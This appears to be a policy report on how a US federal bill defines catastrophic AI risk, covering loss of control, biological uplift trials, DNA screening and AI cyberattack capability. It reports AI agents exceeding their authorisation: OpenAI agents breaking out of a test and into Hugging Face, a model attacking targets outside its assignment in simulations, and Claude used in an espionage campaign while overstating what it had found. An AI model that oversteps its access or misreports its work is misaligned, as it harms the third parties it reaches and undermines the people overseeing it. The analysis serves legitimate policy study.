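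The loss-of-control route requires no crime. If the incident could cause enough harm, it would apply to a model that copied itself to outside computers, and perhaps to one that kept working after its user told it to stop. The definitions section does not explain what "evading control" means, so a trivial failure to follow an instruction could satisfy this part of the definition. Such failures are excluded mainly because they would not meet the casualty and damage thresholds.

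### The exclusions and the public-information tests

The July text excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, such as a military cyber operation, but has no similar exclusion for state police or allied governments. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, if a water utility uses a frontier model only to write daily reports and its separate pump controls fail, the model's developer has not created a catastrophic risk.

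Another exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. It overlaps with the requirement in the weapons route that assistance be "not publicly available", but the two tests differ because assistance can be more than information. It may include suggesting, from a photograph, why an experiment failed, which a textbook cannot do even if it contains every relevant fact.

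To prove that a model's assistance was not publicly available, someone would need a record of what the model provided and would have to search for what people could find elsewhere, though that search can never be complete. They would also have to decide whether a paywalled paper or the same advice sold by a consultant counts as public. A developer will often be able to point to a published source if the comparison is fact by fact, but few public sources other than another AI model will match the whole service, including answers to follow-up questions.

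Researchers could give 100 volunteers a model and an internet connection, give another 100 only the connection, and ask both groups to complete a harmless version of a dangerous task. If 30 succeed with the model and 12 without it, the model has provided uplift, meaning an improvement over what people can do with other tools. That result would help answer the statutory question but not settle it, because the second group may have missed publicly available material.

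The exclusion for public information does not count foundation models as public sources, but the weapons route has no such limit. If a rival published an open-weight model that gave dangerous assistance to anyone who downloaded it, a developer could argue that its own model's identical assistance was now publicly available and no longer counted. Courts often presume that Congress acts deliberately when it includes a phrase in one place and leaves it out in another, which would strengthen the argument. The sponsors could close the gap by adding "from a source other than a foundation model" to the weapons route.

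The developer would make the first judgement in its own risk assessment. If the Secretary of Commerce restricted a model and the developer asked for a hearing, the government would have to justify the order, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. If the developer cited published papers to argue that the information was already public, officials might have to describe exactly which missing details the model had supplied, and they would be reluctant to do that in public.

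### Four invented cases

For example, a company might test a model before releasing it. Volunteers with little laboratory training use the model to make a harmless stand-in for a dangerous pathogen, and it corrects mistakes that no published source discusses. Specialists estimate that releasing the real pathogen in a crowded building could seriously injure several hundred people. This is a catastrophic risk under the July text even though nobody has been hurt, because the tests made the danger foreseeable, public sources do not provide the same help, and a single release of the pathogen could exceed the casualty threshold.

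Suppose a hospital chain uses a frontier model to draft prescriptions. After a faulty update, the model misreads a dosing table, the pharmacists who check its work miss the error, and 60 patients suffer serious injuries in one night. The number of victims is high enough, and the update looks like a single incident. But the model did not help with a weapon, do anything resembling a crime or evade control, so the case clearly falls outside the definition. The patients would have to rely on negligence law and health regulators.

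A harder case is a criminal who tells a model to run telephone scams and never checks its work. Over a year, the model takes an average of $3,000 from each of 400,000 people, or $1.2 billion in total. Theft by false pretence is a listed crime and the oversight is minimal, so whether the definition covers this case depends on whether the thefts count as one incident or 400,000. A prosecutor could point to the single instruction and the single system. The developer could reply that the victims, dates and stories all differed, and that "single" would mean little if a common origin were always enough. The developer's argument is stronger under the July text. The June draft did not require a single incident, so the total would probably have counted under that version.

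In the last case, an experienced programmer plans an attack on a city's water system that could make hundreds of people seriously ill. With a model's help, she writes the attack software in three days instead of three weeks, using methods from published security research. She directs the work herself, which rules out the unsupervised-crime route, and the model never evades control, so only the weapons route remains. The developer would argue that the methods were public and that she could have written the software alone. The government would reply that the finished code did not exist anywhere else and that the model brought the attack forward by 18 days.

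The July text does not make clear whether saving time counts as a material contribution, or whether new code built from known methods is "substantially similar" to what was already public. If the code only applied those methods, the developer would probably win. These questions would not arise in the programmer's case under California's SB 53, because its weapons provision does not cover cyber weapons.

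### The state laws and the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. It covers more kinds of harm than the US texts and sets no minimum number of victims.

| Text | Size of harm | Weapons, serious crime and cyberattacks | Loss of control | Manipulation and rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
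| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Covered, including help with cyber weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act as amended, Illinois SB 315 | The same | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or other grave harm to public safety | Covered | Not a separate category | Not covered |
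| EU Code of Practice | No fixed number | Weapons and cyberattacks covered | Covered | Covered |

The EU also requires developers to report "serious incidents", which include much smaller events. CSIS lists the death of one person, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a violation of fundamental rights as examples. The injuries in the hospital case would be enough for it to qualify.

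### Misuse alone, or loss of control as well

A law limited to misuse would cover people who use a model to do harm, but not models that cause harm nobody intended. Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act comes close to such a law. According to MeriTalk, the bill would have the National Security Agency review models for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

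There are good reasons to limit the definition to misuse. Governments have dealt with weapons and hackers for decades and employ specialists who understand them. Testers can ask a model for help with a specified task and compare its answers with other sources. Loss of control is harder to define and test for, and a vague clause could draw regulators into ordinary software faults. A narrower law might also win votes from legislators who consider runaway AI speculative.

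Events in 2026 weakened the last of these reasons. In July, OpenAI agents in an internal evaluation left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had prompted them to attempt advanced hacking, but nobody had told them to attack that company. Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had reached outside organisations without permission. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus whose founding statement cited these cases (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The statement mentions "catastrophic misuse" and "loss of control over advanced systems" together. Saxena reported in September that Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, also counts systems that pursue unintended objectives as a catastrophic risk.

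These incidents are limited as evidence because none came near the statutory limits. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) notes that no incident disclosed by a leading laboratory had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. This does not support a law limited to misuse, however, because no publicly known attack with AI help has killed people on that scale either. The definition concerns future risks in both cases.

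The line between misuse and loss of control is also difficult to draw. If a model breaks into a power company's network because a customer asked it to, that is misuse. If the customer asked only for a security report and the model broke in to produce it, that is closer to loss of control. The victims suffer the same harm in both cases, and a developer testing the model would look for much the same hacking ability. The safeguards differ, however. Refusing dangerous requests may stop the malicious customer, but the developer needs containment and monitoring to stop a model that goes beyond a harmless request. A misuse-only floor would give the developer no federal duty to work on the second problem.

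Anthropic's own draft federal bill covers both misuse and loss of control. According to Baker Botts, the government could ask a court to block a model only over a near-term risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as the July text. Because those thresholds also apply to escapes, including loss of control would not make every failed test count as a catastrophe. Defining "evading control" would be a better answer to the worry about vagueness. The definition could cover, for example, continuing to act after a valid order to stop or gaining access that the developer has not authorised.

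Even that definition would miss some of what worries supporters of stronger laws, such as recursive self-improvement. A model that designs its successor on the company's instructions is not evading anyone, but people could gradually lose their understanding of the systems without any single incident. The November revision would address recursive self-improvement through separate duties, and some officials want to restrict it directly. California's governor released recommendations on 18 November that include a power to cap its development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

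Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested on 30 November that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. Texas Democrat Greg Casar replied that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. These proposals go well beyond defining catastrophic risk, since they would restrict a method of development before anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous.

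### Manipulation, child safety and discrimination

Other critics think the definition leaves out harms people already experience. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, objected in June that states had done far more about child safety and consumer protection than the draft Great American AI Act would. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said in a statement that ArcaMax carried. Supporters of a wider law can also cite the EU, which covers manipulation and fundamental rights as well as weapons.

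Supporters of the narrow bills reply that a focused law is easier to pass and enforce. One endorsement of the July bill, which Capitol Releases reproduces, praises "a targeted, risk-based approach that puts oversight where it's actually needed". The coverage threshold strengthens this argument, because a law that binds only frontier developers would miss many of the companies responsible for other harms. An employer can discriminate with a hiring model trained with a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, and a companion app can harm a child with a model of modest size. Rules against manipulation also raise a difficulty in the United States, where the First Amendment protects much persuasive speech.

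Adding discrimination to the list of routes would not be enough either, because a model that unfairly rejects 100,000 loan applications kills nobody, destroys no property and causes no single incident. The bill would need a second definition of harm, with its own limits and probably its own regulator. Crowell & Moring treats civil rights and workers' welfare as separate priorities for the next Congress, which suggests that they are more likely to advance in separate bills.

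Steinhauser's objection was strongest against the June draft, because the July text preempts less state law and a floor would preempt even less. Neither the July text nor a floor protects children in states that have passed no law, so the critics still have a case for federal rules on these harms, though not a strong one for putting those rules in a statute with thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage.

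## Biological misuse

The weapons route in the July text depends on whether a model gives people help that they could not get from public sources. For biological weapons, researchers can't measure this uplift directly, because no responsible laboratory would test whether volunteers can use a dangerous pathogen, so they measure it on harmless substitutes. The results depend heavily on whom they recruit, what they let the comparison group use and what they count as success. The bill's definition doesn't specify any of these.

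### From a legal phrase to a measurement

Most studies assume that the user is a novice. Novices far outnumber virologists, so a model that made them competent would greatly increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. But experts can do more with good advice and are quicker to notice bad advice. The July text covers help to anyone, so a model that is useless to students could still meet the definition by helping a trained scientist. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a September report in which Anthropic said that people had got around its models' biological safeguards. They were "working scientists", and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm.

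Studies usually compare people who use the model with people who have the internet but no language model. A stricter design would also give the comparison group any free open-weight model, but then a new model's measured uplift would shrink whenever a rival released a good open-weight model. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework avoids this by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

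Measures of success range from test scores to finished laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test, written by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about fixing failed experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of the test, while recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent. In a separate study by Scale AI, biology novices with access to models scored 28 percent, which was better than the experts but only about half as well as the models alone. The models in the two studies may have differed, but the gap suggests that novices often fail to ask the right question or recognise the right answer.

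### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether models help novices in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, each had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they knew more science than the average member of the public.

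Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

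The researchers had decided in advance to count the people who completed three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) did so. With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

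The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Its designers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers therefore pooled the evidence from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that models multiply the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. Under their statistical assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the true factor is between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 86 percent probability that it is above 1. People with models also got further through the tasks, and more of them reached each step for 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

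The July text sets no figure for how much uplift is material, so it is hard to say whether a factor of 1.4 qualifies. Suppose 200 people a year tried to make a biological weapon and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. One would succeed about every 50 years. If the factor of 1.42 applied to the whole attempt, the interval would fall to about 35 years, and the ends of the factor's credible range would give intervals of 68 and 19 years. These estimates also assume that access to models does not increase the number of people who try.

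The trial also left out some steps an attacker would have to take, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The uplift in a real attempt could therefore be smaller or larger than the trial's estimate, depending on how well models help with those steps.

The result is much weaker evidence about current models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate and mention newer biology tools that make fewer errors. For SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* One task involved a planning decision that participants could make entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group counted as getting it right, but only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

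That raises the apparent success rate at the hands-on stage from 21 percent to 41 percent. The 29 may have been the more able participants, so better advice might not have brought the others up to the same rate. But the models' mistakes clearly account for some failures that readers of the trial had blamed on clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, and they expect that future trials could show more uplift. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best direct evidence on novices is more than a year old.

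### Why developers' ratings differ from the trial

OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" in biological capability since July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. Under its framework, a High model can give a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this but was applying the rating as a precaution. Anthropic had taken a similar step two months earlier with Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's own threshold.

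Anthropic now uses two thresholds, given in its September 2026 system card, the technical report it publishes with a model. CB-1 concerns significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns helping more capable groups with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. The trial by Hong and colleagues is relevant to CB-1 and to OpenAI's High rating. It provides almost no evidence about CB-2, because an experiment with undergraduates cannot measure how much a model helps a team of specialists.

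A precautionary rating and a trial that finds no significant effect can both be correct. The rating depends on whether the developer can rule out serious uplift, while the trial tests whether the data establish any uplift. Data consistent with anything from a large reduction to a doubling can neither rule out serious uplift nor establish that there is any. A company that waits for proof may discover serious uplift too late, while acting too early mainly inconveniences biologists whose legitimate questions its filters refuse.

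Results also depend on what a trial measures. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with the internet averaged 25 percent on the graders' scale, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent. Writing a plan is the sort of work language models do best. Participants in the laboratory trial had to handle equipment and keep cells alive, and both groups in that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

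| Evidence | User | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Models alone | Leading experts | Answers to written questions | 55 to 61 percent against 22 percent |
| Anthropic's planning trial, 2025 | People using Claude Opus 4 | People with the internet only | Score for a written plan | 63 percent against 25 percent |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices using mid-2025 models | Novices with the internet only | Completed core laboratory tasks | 5.2 percent against 6.6 percent |

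Commercial interests can push a rating in either direction. A company may rate a model low to avoid the expense of strong safeguards, or high for the publicity of having built something powerful. At present OpenAI can declare a model High without admitting anything to a regulator. If a federal law attached restrictions to that declaration, developers would have a reason to demand stronger evidence before making it, and precautionary ratings like those of 2025 might become rarer. The minimum requirements for thresholds expected from the Under Secretary under the July text could guard against this by specifying what a developer must do when its evidence is inconclusive.

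### Specialised biological models

Some of the models that worry biologists are trained on DNA sequences. One is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025. It can predict the effects of mutations or propose new sequences. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is about one forty-fifth of the general threshold. Evo 2 would probably fall outside the July text at any size, because it is not a general-purpose model.

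President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models trained mainly on biological sequence data to report to the government if training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Evo 2 used about 22 times the biological threshold, and a smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion nucleotides of training data, used almost exactly the threshold amount. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the July text has no equivalent threshold.

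Restoring the threshold of 10^23 operations would be simple, but computing power is an even rougher guide to danger for biological models than for chatbots. Training data matters at least as much. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, so that the model would be poor at designing them. A much smaller model trained on those viruses might be more dangerous and still fall below the threshold. Biological models are also often developed by universities and non-profits that publish the weights for other scientists, and duties written for companies with billions of dollars would suit them badly.

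There is good evidence that AI can help design working viruses. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an August 2026 study in *Science* in which researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 functional viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria and may be useful in medicine. A novice could not easily have repeated the work, because the researchers had to choose among the designs, then build and test them.

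A frontier chatbot that can run scientific software might make a specialised design tool more dangerous by operating it for someone who does not understand it. The July text would cover the chatbot's developer if the chatbot materially contributed to the risk, but would still place no duty on the design tool's developer.

Other federal rules leave the same gap. The White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research applies when scientists plan to make a dangerous agent they designed on a computer. According to the Congressional Research Service, it does not prohibit purely computational work, including developing design software, unless the work involves a country or other entity of concern. Federal policy therefore relies on stopping a dangerous design when someone tries to turn it into physical DNA.

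### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA online from specialised companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If an order looks dangerous, staff ask what the DNA is for before deciding whether to make it. Some laboratories also own benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA on site.

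US policy on nucleic acid synthesis screening began with voluntary measures. In 2002, chemists showed that they could make poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening software of the mid-2000s to private efforts that followed. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding in April 2024 (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House published it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

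The new policy requires anyone who receives federal life sciences money to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that certified suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and run orders above a minimum length through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. New benchtop machines must block any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

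The policy does not bind privately funded companies, laboratories or individuals, who may still buy from a supplier that does no screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays further criticism from a report in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but worried that a buyer could split a dangerous order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to take back older benchtop machines. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money for all its new work.

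Congress had three bills before it in 2026 that bear on these gaps:

- **S. 3741**, from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States to screen, whoever the buyer is.
- **H.R. 10197**, a bipartisan House bill of 31 August on the same subject, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).
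- **H.R. 3029** would support voluntary standards and authorise 5 million dollars a year for NIST from 2027 to 2031. It reached the Senate in July, as BillTrack50 records.

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write the rules and require a review at least every two years. Suppliers would have to submit information about suspicious orders, in a form that protects customers' privacy, to a shared system that could detect an order split among several suppliers. Auditors would place test orders at random intervals. A court could impose damages of up to $500,000 on an individual and $750,000 on a company. The bill would cover suppliers that sell to people in the United States, including foreign companies, but not American companies that sell only abroad.

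All three bills will lapse in January unless they pass before then. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants their sponsors to merge the two mandatory bills, extend the duty to sales abroad, and pass the result early in the next Congress.

### The case for putting the federal minimum here

A screening law would apply whatever model an attacker used, even if they used none. It would cover people who use an open-weight model, a Chinese model or a design tool such as Evo 2, none of which an American law on frontier developers can fully control. Regulators could also avoid most of the argument about uplift, because an inspector can place a test order and see whether the supplier catches it.

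Many of the companies concerned want a law requiring DNA synthesis screening. Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier that already screens, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a competitor can skip the checks and win the order. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, along with leading DNA manufacturers. The AI companies' support is more self-interested than the manufacturers', since the costs would fall on another industry. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over its regulator, among the risks of a screening regime.

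Screening has to be nearly universal to work well. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out four goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a funder that also supported the laboratory trial. Legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily, and attackers should not be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 percent applies only to suppliers that screen, meeting both targets exactly would mean that 72 percent of all suppliers catch a dangerous order. A law requiring every supplier to screen could raise the share that do so much faster than a rule for federal grantees.

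Screening software also has to keep up with AI. In October 2025 a study in *Science* found that screening programs missed some protein sequences that AI tools had redesigned. The tests took place only on computers, so they did not establish that the redesigned proteins would be harmful. The software companies issued fixes before publication, but this required researchers with access to the latest design tools, which is a reason for NIST to work with the tools' developers. The $5 million a year in H.R. 3029 would help, although Congress would still have to appropriate it.

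Gronvall's broader objection is harder to answer because no software update can address it. People can obtain or alter a dangerous organism without ordering its DNA, and a supplier's check doesn't address chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A model might help with any of these. The government also learns little from screening about what new models can do, whereas a developer can find out before release and watch for suspicious use afterwards.

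Mandatory screening still looks like the better first use of federal law against biological weapons made from synthetic DNA. It covers more attackers, and inspectors can test it more easily than they can test a developer's judgement about uplift. A frontier law would add early warning and some protection against the routes that screening misses. The two would reinforce each other if developers had to tell NIST when a model became able to produce designs that current screening software cannot recognise, but neither the July text nor S. 3741 expressly requires that.

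Congress can also pass a screening law without settling the dispute over state AI laws. S. 3741 has no clause on state law, so a state screening law would probably survive if suppliers could comply with both. Gammack would prefer a single national rule to differing state rules and cites California's Assembly Bill 1864, which would set similar requirements there. But he objects to the cost of dealing with several sets of screening rules, and a strong federal requirement would give states less reason to write their own.

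## Cyberattacks and critical infrastructure

A person who needs synthetic DNA has to buy it, or buy a machine that makes it, so the law can regulate the seller. Cyberattacks have no comparable bottleneck, because an attacker needs little more than code, a computer and an internet connection. The law can still regulate the models that help attackers, as a frontier law would, and the organisations that attackers target. A 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents will partly regulate those organisations once its rules take effect.

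### Capability and target

Cyber risk and infrastructure risk are different subjects, though debates about these bills often treat them as one. Cyber capability is a model's skill at finding flaws in software and using them to get into computer systems, while critical infrastructure is a class of targets. An attack on a fashion retailer takes cyber capability but threatens no critical infrastructure. A model that runs part of an electricity grid could black out a city through a bad decision, without any hacking.

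A House amendment drafted for Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, treats help with an offensive cyber weapon and the disruption of critical infrastructure as separate AI security risks (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A disruption would count only if it was reasonably likely to have a significant effect on security, the national economy or public health. The July text of the FRONTIER Act covers help with cyber weapons and unsupervised cyberattacks, whatever the target, but its definitions section does not define "cyberattack" or critical infrastructure.

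Congress could borrow the existing federal definition of critical infrastructure. 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e), which dates from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, defines it as physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. A bill before the Senate, part of Senator Mark Warner's July proposals, adopts this definition by reference, according to the text on his website (U.S. Senate, 2026).

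The statute does not list industries, but presidential directives of 2013 and 2024 name 16 sectors: chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; the defence industrial base; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; healthcare and public health; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; transportation; and water and wastewater. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) notes that most companies operate in at least one.

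Belonging to a sector is therefore a much weaker test than meeting the statutory definition. Casinos and hotels, for example, belong to the commercial facilities sector. MGM Resorts estimated that a 2023 cyberattack cost it about $100 million, but few people would call its booking system vital to the United States. A bill that covered every attack on a company in the 16 sectors would cover most of the economy. Using the statutory definition instead would leave officials and courts to decide which systems are vital.

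### What tests of current models have found

The most informative public tests of cyber capability come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines frontier models. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, a later version of Mythos completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

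Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version was better, since a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. But either result matters if an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, three attempts have a 66 percent chance of at least one success. At 60 percent per attempt, that chance rises to 94 percent.

A real attacker might not get three attempts. The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute said it could not tell from the test whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended organisation. But many organisations are not well defended, and small hospitals and water utilities often have nobody monitoring their networks at night.

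A second simulation, of an industrial control system, is more relevant to infrastructure. Such systems open valves, run pumps and switch equipment on and off, so an attacker who controls one can cause physical damage. The April version of Mythos failed this test, and the May version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation was a simplified copy of one plant, and real plants differ in ways that make an attack hard to repeat at another plant.

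The institute also estimates how fast these abilities are growing. It measures the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that the newest models had exceeded that trend. The difference matters to anyone writing a statute, because over two years, doubling every eight months multiplies the task length by 8, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34.

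OpenAI's ratings of its own models also rose quickly. In February 2026 it treated a model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September it rated its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as its first "Critical" model. Under the company's April 2025 framework, a model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI made the assessment itself and outsiders cannot fully check it, but a company preparing to sell a model has little commercial reason to exaggerate a rating that obliges it to restrict the product.

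In a later test, the British institute ran a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The public version of Astra has the filters, but filters that stop a customer's malicious requests do not necessarily stop a model from exceeding a legitimate one, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

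### An espionage campaign and the dispute over it

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, is the best-known account of real misuse. The company said that a group it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each operation.

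Several security researchers doubted this account. Such reports normally include technical traces that let other companies check their networks for the same attackers, but Anthropic had not published any. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, questioned why attackers would get such reliable work from a model that often frustrated everyone else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people in order to have open-weight models regulated out of existence. China's government denied involvement. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

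Anthropic's own report supports part of the sceptics' case. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its claims. The critics mostly disputed how independent and how new the operation was, and few denied that it had happened. The 80 to 90 percent figure remains one company's estimate from its own records. It also describes a 2025 model, and the British tests suggest that the 2026 models can do considerably more without help.

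Under the July text, this campaign would probably not count as a catastrophe. Nobody died, so the theft would have to meet the property test, and it is unclear whether the owner of a copied trade secret has "lost" it while still holding the original. A court would also have to decide whether four to six human decisions in an operation amounted to meaningful oversight.

### The same skill for attack and defence

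A security engineer looking for flaws in her employer's software does much the same work as a thief looking for a way in. Both want an AI model to find mistakes in the code, and both may want proof that the mistakes are exploitable. The differences are who owns the system and what they do afterwards, which a model often cannot infer from the request.

Defenders have gained a great deal from this ability. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system. Anthropic gave large software and security companies early access so they could fix their products first. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said a single release in April fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos. A skilled enough attacker could have found those flaws, but Mozilla fixed them before most attackers could use a comparable model.

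Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it. At the announcement, Anthropic said that more than 99 percent of the flaws Mythos had found were still unfixed. Mozilla can send a Firefox update to hundreds of millions of computers within days. A water utility may run control equipment that is 20 years old, from a manufacturer that no longer exists, and it cannot stop the pumps whenever an update arrives. The United States has nearly 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 3,300 people.

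The argument that AI favours defenders is strongest for modern software with a well-funded owner, and weakest for much of the infrastructure that the bills are meant to protect. It may well hold in the long run, when developers use models to check code before anyone installs it. But during the transition, attackers will have models that can find old flaws faster than small operators can replace old equipment.

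The discovery of Mythos's capabilities also changed federal policy. According to CSIS, the White House had opposed new AI rules but briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, compared the idea to proving a product safe before it is "released in the wild". The White House settled for the voluntary reviews that Trump ordered in June.

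### Refusals, vetted access and staged release

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them. These measures protect inexpensively against casual misuse, but the dual-use problem makes it hard to tell dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Suppose a model receives a million security questions a month, and 100 of them come from criminals. A filter that blocks 95 percent of the criminals' questions and 2 percent of the others would stop 95 dangerous requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones. Loosening the filter would block fewer legitimate requests but let more dangerous ones through.

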